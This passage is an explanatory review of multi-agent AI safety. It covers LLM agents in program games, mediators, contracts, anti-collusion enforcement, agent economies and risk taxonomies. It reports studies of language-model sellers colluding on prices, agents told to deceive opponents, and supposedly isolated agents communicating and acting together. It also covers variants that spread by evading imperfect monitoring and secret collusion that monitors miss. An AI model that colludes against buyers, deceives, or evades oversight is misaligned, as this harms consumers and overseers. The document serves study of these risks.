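which is highest at c = 1 if ε is below one half. At ε = 0.05, a counterpart that always defects earns 1.1 instead of 2.

Agents in a market would rarely see each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues proved that partial information does not help if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. The pure equilibria then produce only outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For example, a trading partner might test an agent on sample cases before dealing with it. If the agent can recognise the test, it can cooperate during the test and defect afterwards, so passing does not commit it to cooperating.

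### Language models that submit code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can read such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. In a real agreement, an agent would also need to know how the program treats partners that do not always cooperate.

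Agents built on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a contest over coins on a grid. Over ten stages, each agent could revise its code after seeing its opponent's previous program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

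To see which type would last, the researchers simulated a population in which types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the coin game, plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-honest population was stable, but so was an all-deceptive one. The initial mix therefore determined the outcome, as the first few guests did in the attendance game.

Letting agents read each other's code may have contributed little to the cooperation in this study. The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved towards rules that repay cooperation with cooperation. Such rules work in repeated games even when players can't see each other's code.

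### Mediators and contracts

A mediator acts for everyone who delegates to it, following a rule that all players know in advance. Suppose a mediator in the same prisoner's dilemma cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
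| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating to the mediator always earns a player more than cooperating directly. It never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player also delegates. A shared signal such as a traffic light could not sustain cooperation, because a player told to cooperate would still gain by defecting. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to delegate.

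This rule becomes fragile in a large group. If 50 agents each delegate independently 98 per cent of the time, all 50 delegate only 36 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the mediator defects on behalf of those who did delegate. The mediator could instead cooperate even if one agent does not delegate, but then each agent would have an incentive to be that one while the others cooperate.

Contracts change the payoffs instead. Suppose the two players agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1.5, while cooperating earns 2. Cooperating against a defector earns 1.5, while defecting earns 1. Cooperating is better in each case, so both players cooperate and nobody pays. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

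A promised payment can also settle which of several equilibria occurs. In an example from *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025), two firms choose how their negotiating agents will communicate. If both choose ordinary language, the first firm earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both choose a structured format, the first earns 3 and the second earns 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. An outside party promises the first firm 6 if it chooses ordinary language and the second does not. Ordinary language is then the first firm's best choice whatever the second does, so the second chooses it too, and the outside party never has to pay. However, the promise lets the outside party decide which firm earns more.

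### Which mechanisms worked for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these devices across six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player gains by defecting. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. In the mediation and contract conditions, the models proposed and voted on the mediators or contracts themselves, and software enforced the winner. Models kept the same partners in the repetition condition, while in the reputation condition they met new partners each round and saw their records.

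| Mechanism | Six models in equal numbers | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including records of partners' past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

*Share of the gain from full cooperation that the models achieved.*

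Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with fuller records can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each of them, so the theorem does not predict which mechanism will work best. The models cooperated less when they had the fuller reputation records, although in theory these should help because they show whether a past defection was a justified punishment.

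Contracts also worked better than mediation or repetition with three players. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, mediation achieved 83 per cent of the possible gain and contracts 84 per cent. In a game where three players contributed to a shared pot, contracts achieved 88 per cent, but mediation achieved only 47 per cent and repetition 33 per cent. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and with three players there are more chances for one to stay out. A contract in force can make cooperation worthwhile even if someone else defects. These games had at most three players, so the results are weak evidence about markets with thousands.

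The high figures in the last column come from a simulation that changed how common each model was, but not how any model played. In that simulation, GPT-4o, which delegated unreliably, nearly disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues included no agents designed to exploit the contracts, leaving those for future work. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. In the mixed population, Gemini without reasoning received 114 per cent of the gain that full cooperation would have brought it, while Claude received only 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

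### Written rules and enforced rules

The models in CoopEval agreed to their contracts, but a regulator has to impose rules on firms that would rather collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on pairs of language-model firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods. These firms can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one good.

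Some pairs faced no rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. The rest operated under a governance graph, a public document that lists the statuses a firm can have, the evidence that moves it from one to another and the ways back to good standing. Software monitored production and applied the rules. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. The principle is that collusion stops paying when

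p × S ≥ the extra profit from collusion,

where p is the chance of a sanction and S is its cost. If collusion adds $100 a round and leads to a sanction one time in four, the sanction must cost at least $400.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

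*90 runs for each condition.*

Enforced rules lowered the average collusion score in all six combinations of models. The written ban made little difference overall, though pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it, scoring 3.60 instead of 2.93.

The improvement in the score probably overstates the benefit to buyers. The score and the enforcement software both relied on how concentrated each market was and how far each firm specialised. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a firm could learn to stay below the thresholds and look competitive whether or not buyers got a better deal. Profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests a real effect, but the fines may account for part of the drop. The threat of sanctions alone was not enough to keep firms within the rules, since the software issued 427 fines, nearly five per run. Firms under enforced rules also received an updated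 notice every round with advice on how to recover their standing, so some of the change may come from better feedback rather than fear of fines.

### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested remedies for collusion directly on prices. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers competed for 300 periods, with seven runs for each remedy. Its collusion index is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price.

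| Remedy | Collusion index | Runs above the equilibrium price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted from profits | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The deduction grew with the size and duration of a seller's overcharge. Nobody told the sellers about it, and their written plans showed no clear sign that they had recognised it, so they may just have found that high prices earned less. But the software needed to know the competitive and monopoly prices to calculate the deduction, and a real regulator could only estimate them. The third seller set its prices around the old two-seller equilibrium rather than undercutting aggressively, yet both original sellers ended up below the equilibrium for the new market.

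The sellers in these results had a prompt that told them to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. With a different prompt, which encouraged some risky pricing and mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, the index was −0.17 without any remedy. Changing the prompt therefore lowered prices more than the warning or the damages did, but a seller that profits from high prices has no reason to adopt the new wording.

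### An economy with a boundary

Rules may still fail, so another approach is to limit how far the damage can spread. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately building "sandbox" economies, linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other behind a controlled boundary. Otherwise, they expect a large agent economy to emerge by accident and mix freely with the human one.

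Tomašev and colleagues argue that safeguards have to be in place beforehand, mainly because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. The 2010 Flash Crash happened among much simpler programs, and a similar crash in an open agent economy could spread to ordinary businesses and households. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight wherever it is exchanged for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues also see the currency as a way to steer agents. For example, an agent that gives up a hotel room could receive compensation to spend on something its user wants more.

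A completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to book real hotels and buy real goods. The boundary can only be partial, and it protects less as more of the economy moves inside. It is also hard to maintain, because each firm gains by connecting its agents to as many customers as possible, while everyone shares the risk of contagion. Insulation is therefore a collective action problem. A limit on exchange could also cause a run, because agents that expect the limit to tighten have a reason to convert their money before it does. Tomašev and colleagues propose a design but don't test it, so the size of these effects is unknown.

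### Agreements that harm outsiders

Any device that stabilises cooperation can also stabilise collusion. The two growers who shared a market each brought 4 tonnes in equilibrium and earned 16. Suppose a mediator brings 3 tonnes for each grower if both delegate to it, and 4 tonnes for a grower who delegates alone. If both delegate, each earns 18. A grower who stays out while the other delegates faces a rival with 4 tonnes and can earn at most 16, so neither gains by staying out. The growers don't need to trust each other or make threats themselves, and buyers pay 6 a tonne instead of 4. A company that supplies pricing software to competing sellers is well placed to act as such a mediator.

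CoopEval's theorem also applies to this case, because it depends only on the players' payoffs and the buyers are not players. Tewolde and colleagues warn of this risk themselves. Duclaux and colleagues used mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion. When programs knew more about each other, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and more of it survived in simulated evolution. Hiding information can therefore help prevent collusion, just as hiding rivals' prices made language-model sellers compete harder. But it also makes useful agreements harder to sustain, so a designer has to decide which agreements to support.

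Someone then has to enforce that decision. Human cartels break down partly because courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. Software that executes contracts automatically would enforce them unless someone programmed it not to. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that payments are practical on commercial platforms that already charge for use, while open or decentralised systems often have no authority to collect them. A platform that can enforce rules may also have the wrong incentives, such as a preference for high prices if it earns a commission on sales.

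A participant may oppose a rule that raises the combined payoff if the rule lowers its own. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, one of two bargaining parties can use a tool that strengthens its position. Banning the tool raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers that party's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85. It would therefore resist the ban unless the other party shared some of the gain.

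A mediator that many agents use also brings back the problem of shared models. If its rule contains an error, it makes the same mistake for all its clients at once, and agents that have delegated their decisions to it cannot correct the mistake by acting differently.

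## How does safety analysis change when an AI system mostly meets other AI systems?

A developer that tested such a mediator with one client at a time might notice the error in its rule but would underestimate the damage. Most AI safety testing shares this weakness. Testers usually give one model requests from people, or a fixed set of tasks and tools, count how often it does something harmful, and infer how it will behave in use. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact with each other.

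### Where the usual inference breaks down

A safety test measures the average harm a model does in situations drawn from a fixed collection. The result carries over to real use if the situations there resemble the tested ones. This is often a fair assumption for a chatbot, because most people do not change what they ask when the model's answers change slightly. Some users do look for weaknesses, but developers test for that too.

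When a model mostly meets other models, the situations it faces depend largely on what those models do, which in turn depends on how it has behaved towards them. Testing it on more cases from D then gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour on D, but not of its behaviour with those models. For example, one language-model seller described earlier kept its price high against one rival but eventually lowered it against another, so a test against either rival would have given the wrong prediction for the other.

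Hammond and colleagues also trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Another model described each road scene to both. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the pair trained on different rules failed in 31. The experiment shows that two models can each follow the rules they learned and still block an ambulance, but it doesn't show how often such clashes will happen, because the researchers deliberately chose rules that conflict.

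Testers also have to know which agents can influence each other, and they may be wrong about that. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents which were supposed to be isolated had communicated and acted together.

### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

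| Failure | Agents' aims | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly | They miss an outcome that all of them want | The two driving models |
| Conflict | Partly shared, partly opposed | Some could do better without making any of the others worse off | Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Collusion | Competing, in a setting where people want competition | They cooperate at other people's expense | Sellers that keep prices near the monopoly level |

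They expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing their own aims, which in these cases lead away from the outcome people want. The earlier experiments partly support this. Newer models were better at matching each other, but a stronger model did worse when the aim was to differ.

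The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Five of them are:

- Information asymmetries: an agent with private information can deceive others, or fail to reach a deal that would suit both sides.
- Network effects: errors spread from agent to agent, and a small change in who deals with whom can alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss useful agreements, while agents that can may also make believable threats.
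- Emergent agency: a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has, as when separate models each carry out one harmless-looking step of a cyberattack.
- Multi-agent security: every link between agents gives an attacker another way in.

Commitments can be dangerous even with simple automation. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

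The other two factors, destabilising dynamics and selection pressures, matter most for questions about equilibrium. Destabilising dynamics may prevent a group from ever settling, and selection pressures may lead it to settle on something harmful. The taxonomy describes how each factor works but does not estimate how likely it is to cause harm.

### Groups that do not settle

Hammond and colleagues argue that looking for equilibria is too static a way to judge the risks from agents that adapt to one another. They treat such a group as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change over time. If the agents' strategies are fixed, only their actions and surroundings change. If the agents learn, their strategies change too, in ways that depend on settings such as the learning rate. The group may then enter a feedback loop, cycle, become chaotic or change its behaviour abruptly.

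Cycles are not always harmful, but they can remove a protection that depends on reaching equilibrium. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. Auctioneers use this format to encourage honest bids. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paes Leme and colleagues in which bidding software that kept adjusting its bids could fail to settle on those honest values, even though the auction's rules were sound.

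Testers can miss an abrupt change, or phase transition, because results from nearby settings don't show that it is close. Suppose each agent in a large group of learning agents has ten neighbours, chooses between two options, and earns 1 for every neighbour that makes the same choice. By the equation for majorities given earlier, the group splits evenly at exploration rates of 6.5 and 5.5. At any rate below 5, an even split is unstable, and at 4.5 about 76 per cent of choices go to one option, which a tester would have little reason to expect from the first two results.

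Speed makes these changes harder to correct, and the problem may arise even when only some participants are fast. Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical models in which a few fast parts can cause sudden shifts in an otherwise slow system, although it is unclear how closely such models match real systems.

As agents adapt, they also make each other's training outdated. A negotiating agent that has practised against only a few styles of opponent may be badly overconfident when it meets a new style. Developers then have a reason to keep updating their agents, and each update changes the behaviour that other agents face.

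When the taxonomy appeared in February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos among leading AI models. The evidence for chaos came mainly from simple learning algorithms in small games, which was enough reason to test for instability but not to predict it.

### When the stable outcome is the harmful one

Selection can change a population even if none of its members learns. Developers copy some AI systems and discard others, and users choose between them, so behaviour that helps a system get copied becomes more common. Which behaviour spreads depends on how people measure success. Suppose an action lowers an agent's score by 1 and its rival's by 3. A developer that keeps agents with high scores will select against this action, but a developer that keeps whichever agent finishes ahead will select for it, because it improves the agent's score relative to its rival's by 2.

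The same pressure can affect different models differently. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at about 80 to 90 per cent among Claude agents, fell from about 70 per cent among GPT-4 agents, and was often below 60 per cent among Gemini agents. These were 2024 models, so the ranking may have changed since.

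*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models selection in a competitive market. In the model, AI software controls machines that make more machines as well as goods for people. Each machine copies its software onto every machine it makes. Firms decide how much electricity to give a machine and can unplug it, but they do not control how it divides its output.

Suppose machines wear out after one period, and H machines sharing a fixed supply of electricity produce 4H/(H + 1) units of output. One machine produces 2 units. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other, which is the most that any number of machines can leave them. Three machines produce 3 units, all of which are used to replace the machines, so people get nothing.

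In the efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one copy of itself, but a software error could create a few machines that make slightly more than one. The market can contain this variant if buyers can see exactly how every machine behaves. The price of machines that copy themselves too much can then fall to zero, leaving firms no reason to supply electricity for extra copies. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, the variant gets as much electricity as the others and spreads.

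Ely and Szentes were most interested in the case between these two, where buyers get an imperfect measurement of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to *a* in either direction. Efficient machines then produce readings between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and a higher reading exposes a variant. Suppose also that buyers scrap all the copies whenever this happens. Each generation, the number of variants that make 1 + ε copies is multiplied by

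(1 + ε) × (1 − the chance of exposure).

If the likelihood of a measurement error falls linearly toward zero as its size approaches *a*, the chance of exposure is ε²/(2*a*²).

| Largest measurement error | Extra copies per machine | Chance of exposure | Change in variants per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | −49.5% |
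| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005% | +0.005% |

Small deviations spread, even though large ones die out. A measurement ten times as accurate eliminates the variant that makes 1 per cent too many copies, but a variant with a still smaller deviation spreads. With greater accuracy, the variants that survive spread more slowly. The variant in the second row doubles in about 140 generations, while the one in the last row takes about 14,000.

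Ely and Szentes proved that if monitoring is at all imperfect, some variant can always invade the efficient economy. The only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. In the example, this is the economy with three machines. It is stable because each machine gets only enough electricity to produce one unit of output, so no variant can make more than one copy. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which holds that competitive equilibria use resources efficiently. Stability in this economy means that small corrections die out and people remain without goods, although economists and engineers usually treat stability as a good sign.

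The result depends on the assumption that measurement errors close to the maximum are extremely rare, which makes tiny deviations almost impossible to catch. If every error up to *a* were equally likely, the chance of exposing a deviation of size ε would be ε/(2*a*). With *a* below 0.5, scrapping exposed machines would remove variants of every size faster than they could multiply. A monitor that catches small deviations in proportion to their size could therefore keep the efficient economy stable. The model also leaves out regulators and engineers who could inspect or rewrite the software.

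*The Selfish Machine* raises a broader objection to theories of this kind, in response to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI systems over humans. Natural selection has no foresight, but people who choose between AI systems do, and they can prefer traits such as docility and obedience. Even a highly competitive market might therefore not favour selfish systems. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

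Selection in Ely and Szentes's model already works through human buyers, so human choice does not fully answer their argument. The buyers fail to stop the variant because they cannot see small deviations. Similarly, people can select AI systems for obedience only as far as they can measure it.

### The same failure rate with a very different risk

A failure rate measured on one agent also doesn't show how failures cluster across agents. Suppose 10,000 agents each handle one case per round, and each fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases on average. The average is then 10 failures per round. If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, so a round with more than 20 failures would be very unusual. If the failures of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.1, the average is still 10, but the formula for shared models gives a standard deviation of about 100.

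The number of failures cannot fall below zero, so a spread that wide around an average of 10 means many rounds with few or no failures and a few rounds with very many. For instance, a particular kind of input might reach all the agents in one round out of 100 and give each a one-in-ten chance of failing. About 1,000 agents would fail together in that round, and none would fail in the other 99.

Suppose the people running this system can repair 50 failures at a time. They would practically never face more than that if the agents failed independently, but correlated failures would overwhelm them in about one round out of 100. Testing one agent on 1,000 randomly chosen cases would find about one failure either way. To tell the two situations apart, testers have to give many agents the same inputs at the same time and record which failures coincide.

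### What an analysis of a population has to specify

A safety claim about a population needs at least six pieces of information that a claim about one model can leave out. Results from earlier sections show why each matters.

| What to specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Mix of models | Prices settled far less often in simulated markets that included GPT sellers |
| Number of agents | Larger groups of GPT-4o agents settled more often on the same word |
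| Connections | A ring of learning agents needs far less exploration to settle than a fully linked group |
| Shared inputs | Groups of GPT-6 Sol agents that shared an identifier were usually unanimous |
| Speed | Prices in the Flash Crash steadied after a brief pause in trading |
| Response to a shock | The same automatic selling rules deepened a sudden crash but softened a slow decline |

A developer cannot test every possibility. With 20 available models, there are 42,504 ways to make up a group of five if a model can appear more than once, even before varying the connections or the speed. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing a model against a varied set of partners, including hostile ones and ones that learn differently from it. Many proofs that learning converges assume that all agents learn in much the same way, which is unrealistic outside a laboratory.

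Existing benchmarks cover part of the risk that arises when agents interact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine focus on this kind of risk, and they have revealed problems that tests of a single agent would miss. In AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark, checking only a system's final output missed 41.7 per cent of violations, because agents also leaked information in messages to each other. In a financial fraud benchmark, collusion roughly doubled the success of fraudulent agents. Colosseum tests for secret collusion while varying how agents are connected. A language model that read the agents' conversations could not reliably detect collusion on its own, so the researchers also needed a measure based on regret.

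However, all nine benchmarks run in controlled environments and give agents a fixed set of tools. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests how failures spread between agents in real deployments, or how coordination develops there over long periods. A benchmark with fixed tools and channels is also unlikely to reveal agents that find their own way to communicate.

Even tests of single agents do not combine into one reliable safety score. Li and colleagues ranked 12 models on four benchmarks, none of which focuses on interaction between agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the rankings was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from four random rankings. A model that is good at refusing harmful requests may be poor at ignoring malicious instructions hidden on a web page. The fact that every member of a population passed a safety test is therefore weak evidence of safety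 unless the test covered the behaviour that matters in that population.

Risk analysts have begun to develop broader methods. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the principle that a collection of safe agents may not be safe as a collection. They describe six ways in which such systems fail:

- one agent's errors spread to others;
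- messages lose or distort information;
- agents built on similar models share weaknesses;
- agents agree with each other's mistakes instead of checking them;
- agents misjudge what others know or intend;
- agents pursue separate goals that produce a poor result overall.

A company might use one agent to process new employees, another to give them computer access, and a third to set up their pay. A mistake by the first could pass through the other two, even if both did their jobs correctly.

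Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing more contact with the real world. At each stage, an organisation should compare several kinds of evidence, including records of how the system behaves and deliberate attempts to make it fail. Their methods address shared models, connections and errors that spread, but only where a single organisation controls all the agents. They explicitly exclude open markets, where competing firms update their agents without telling each other, and most of the pricing and financial examples above involve such markets.

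Testing an open market would require cooperation between developers, who may not want to share unreleased models with rivals. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests, for example through AI safety institutes. They also propose records that cover more than a model card, the standard document that describes one system's performance and intended uses at the time of its release. An "ecosystem graph" would show which products depend on the same models and data, and a "reward report" would track a system that continues to learn. These records would help an analyst find shared models and inputs, but they would not show how the agents respond to each other.

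### Would it be enough to align each agent?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work would be necessary if developers solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. In an online discussion titled *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, one participant argues that aligning individual systems has to come first. On this view, the supposedly isolated agents that acted together in 2026 did not need a group dynamic to misbehave, because each already prioritised its goal over obeying the law or avoiding damage.

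A forum comment is not enough evidence to establish what caused that incident, but the argument applies to any harm that each agent would also cause alone. Aligned agents would not cause that harm, however many there were, and they might also refuse to join agents that did.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, reply that good agents can lose out in a bad environment. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten continue and return with a catch. If owners then expanded the successful group by a fifth each season, it would match the other ninety after about 12 seasons, without any captain's values changing. Human captains also face laws, fines and damage to their reputations, and Bariach and Law argue that AI agents do not yet have an equivalent. They call a population an "unruly swarm" if aligning each member individually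 does not make the population's behaviour predictable.

The example relies on some agents being badly aligned, since it would not work if all 100 captains had turned back. It is reasonable to expect that some agents will be. Hammond and colleagues note that open-source agents in particular may be hard to restrict after release.

Some problems would also remain even if every developer aligned its agents. A seller's agent that keeps prices high may be doing what the seller wants, so aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent collusion or conflict between agents of rival owners. Agents with the same harmless goal can fail too, as the groups that shared an identifier did. Giving each agent its own random number helped those groups, but changing their goal would not have.

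The two sides partly agree. Bariach and Law accept that safer agents make a safer environment more likely and that training them remains essential, but they reject the idea that this is enough. Developers could measure how much each approach would achieve by giving the same model the same task alone and in a group. SafeAgents, a benchmark in Li and colleagues' survey, includes such a comparison. On a set of tests involving risky code, attacks succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time against a single agent and 83.7 per cent against a centrally managed team. About three-quarters of the team's failure rate was therefore already present in the single agent, and the rest appeared only in the team.
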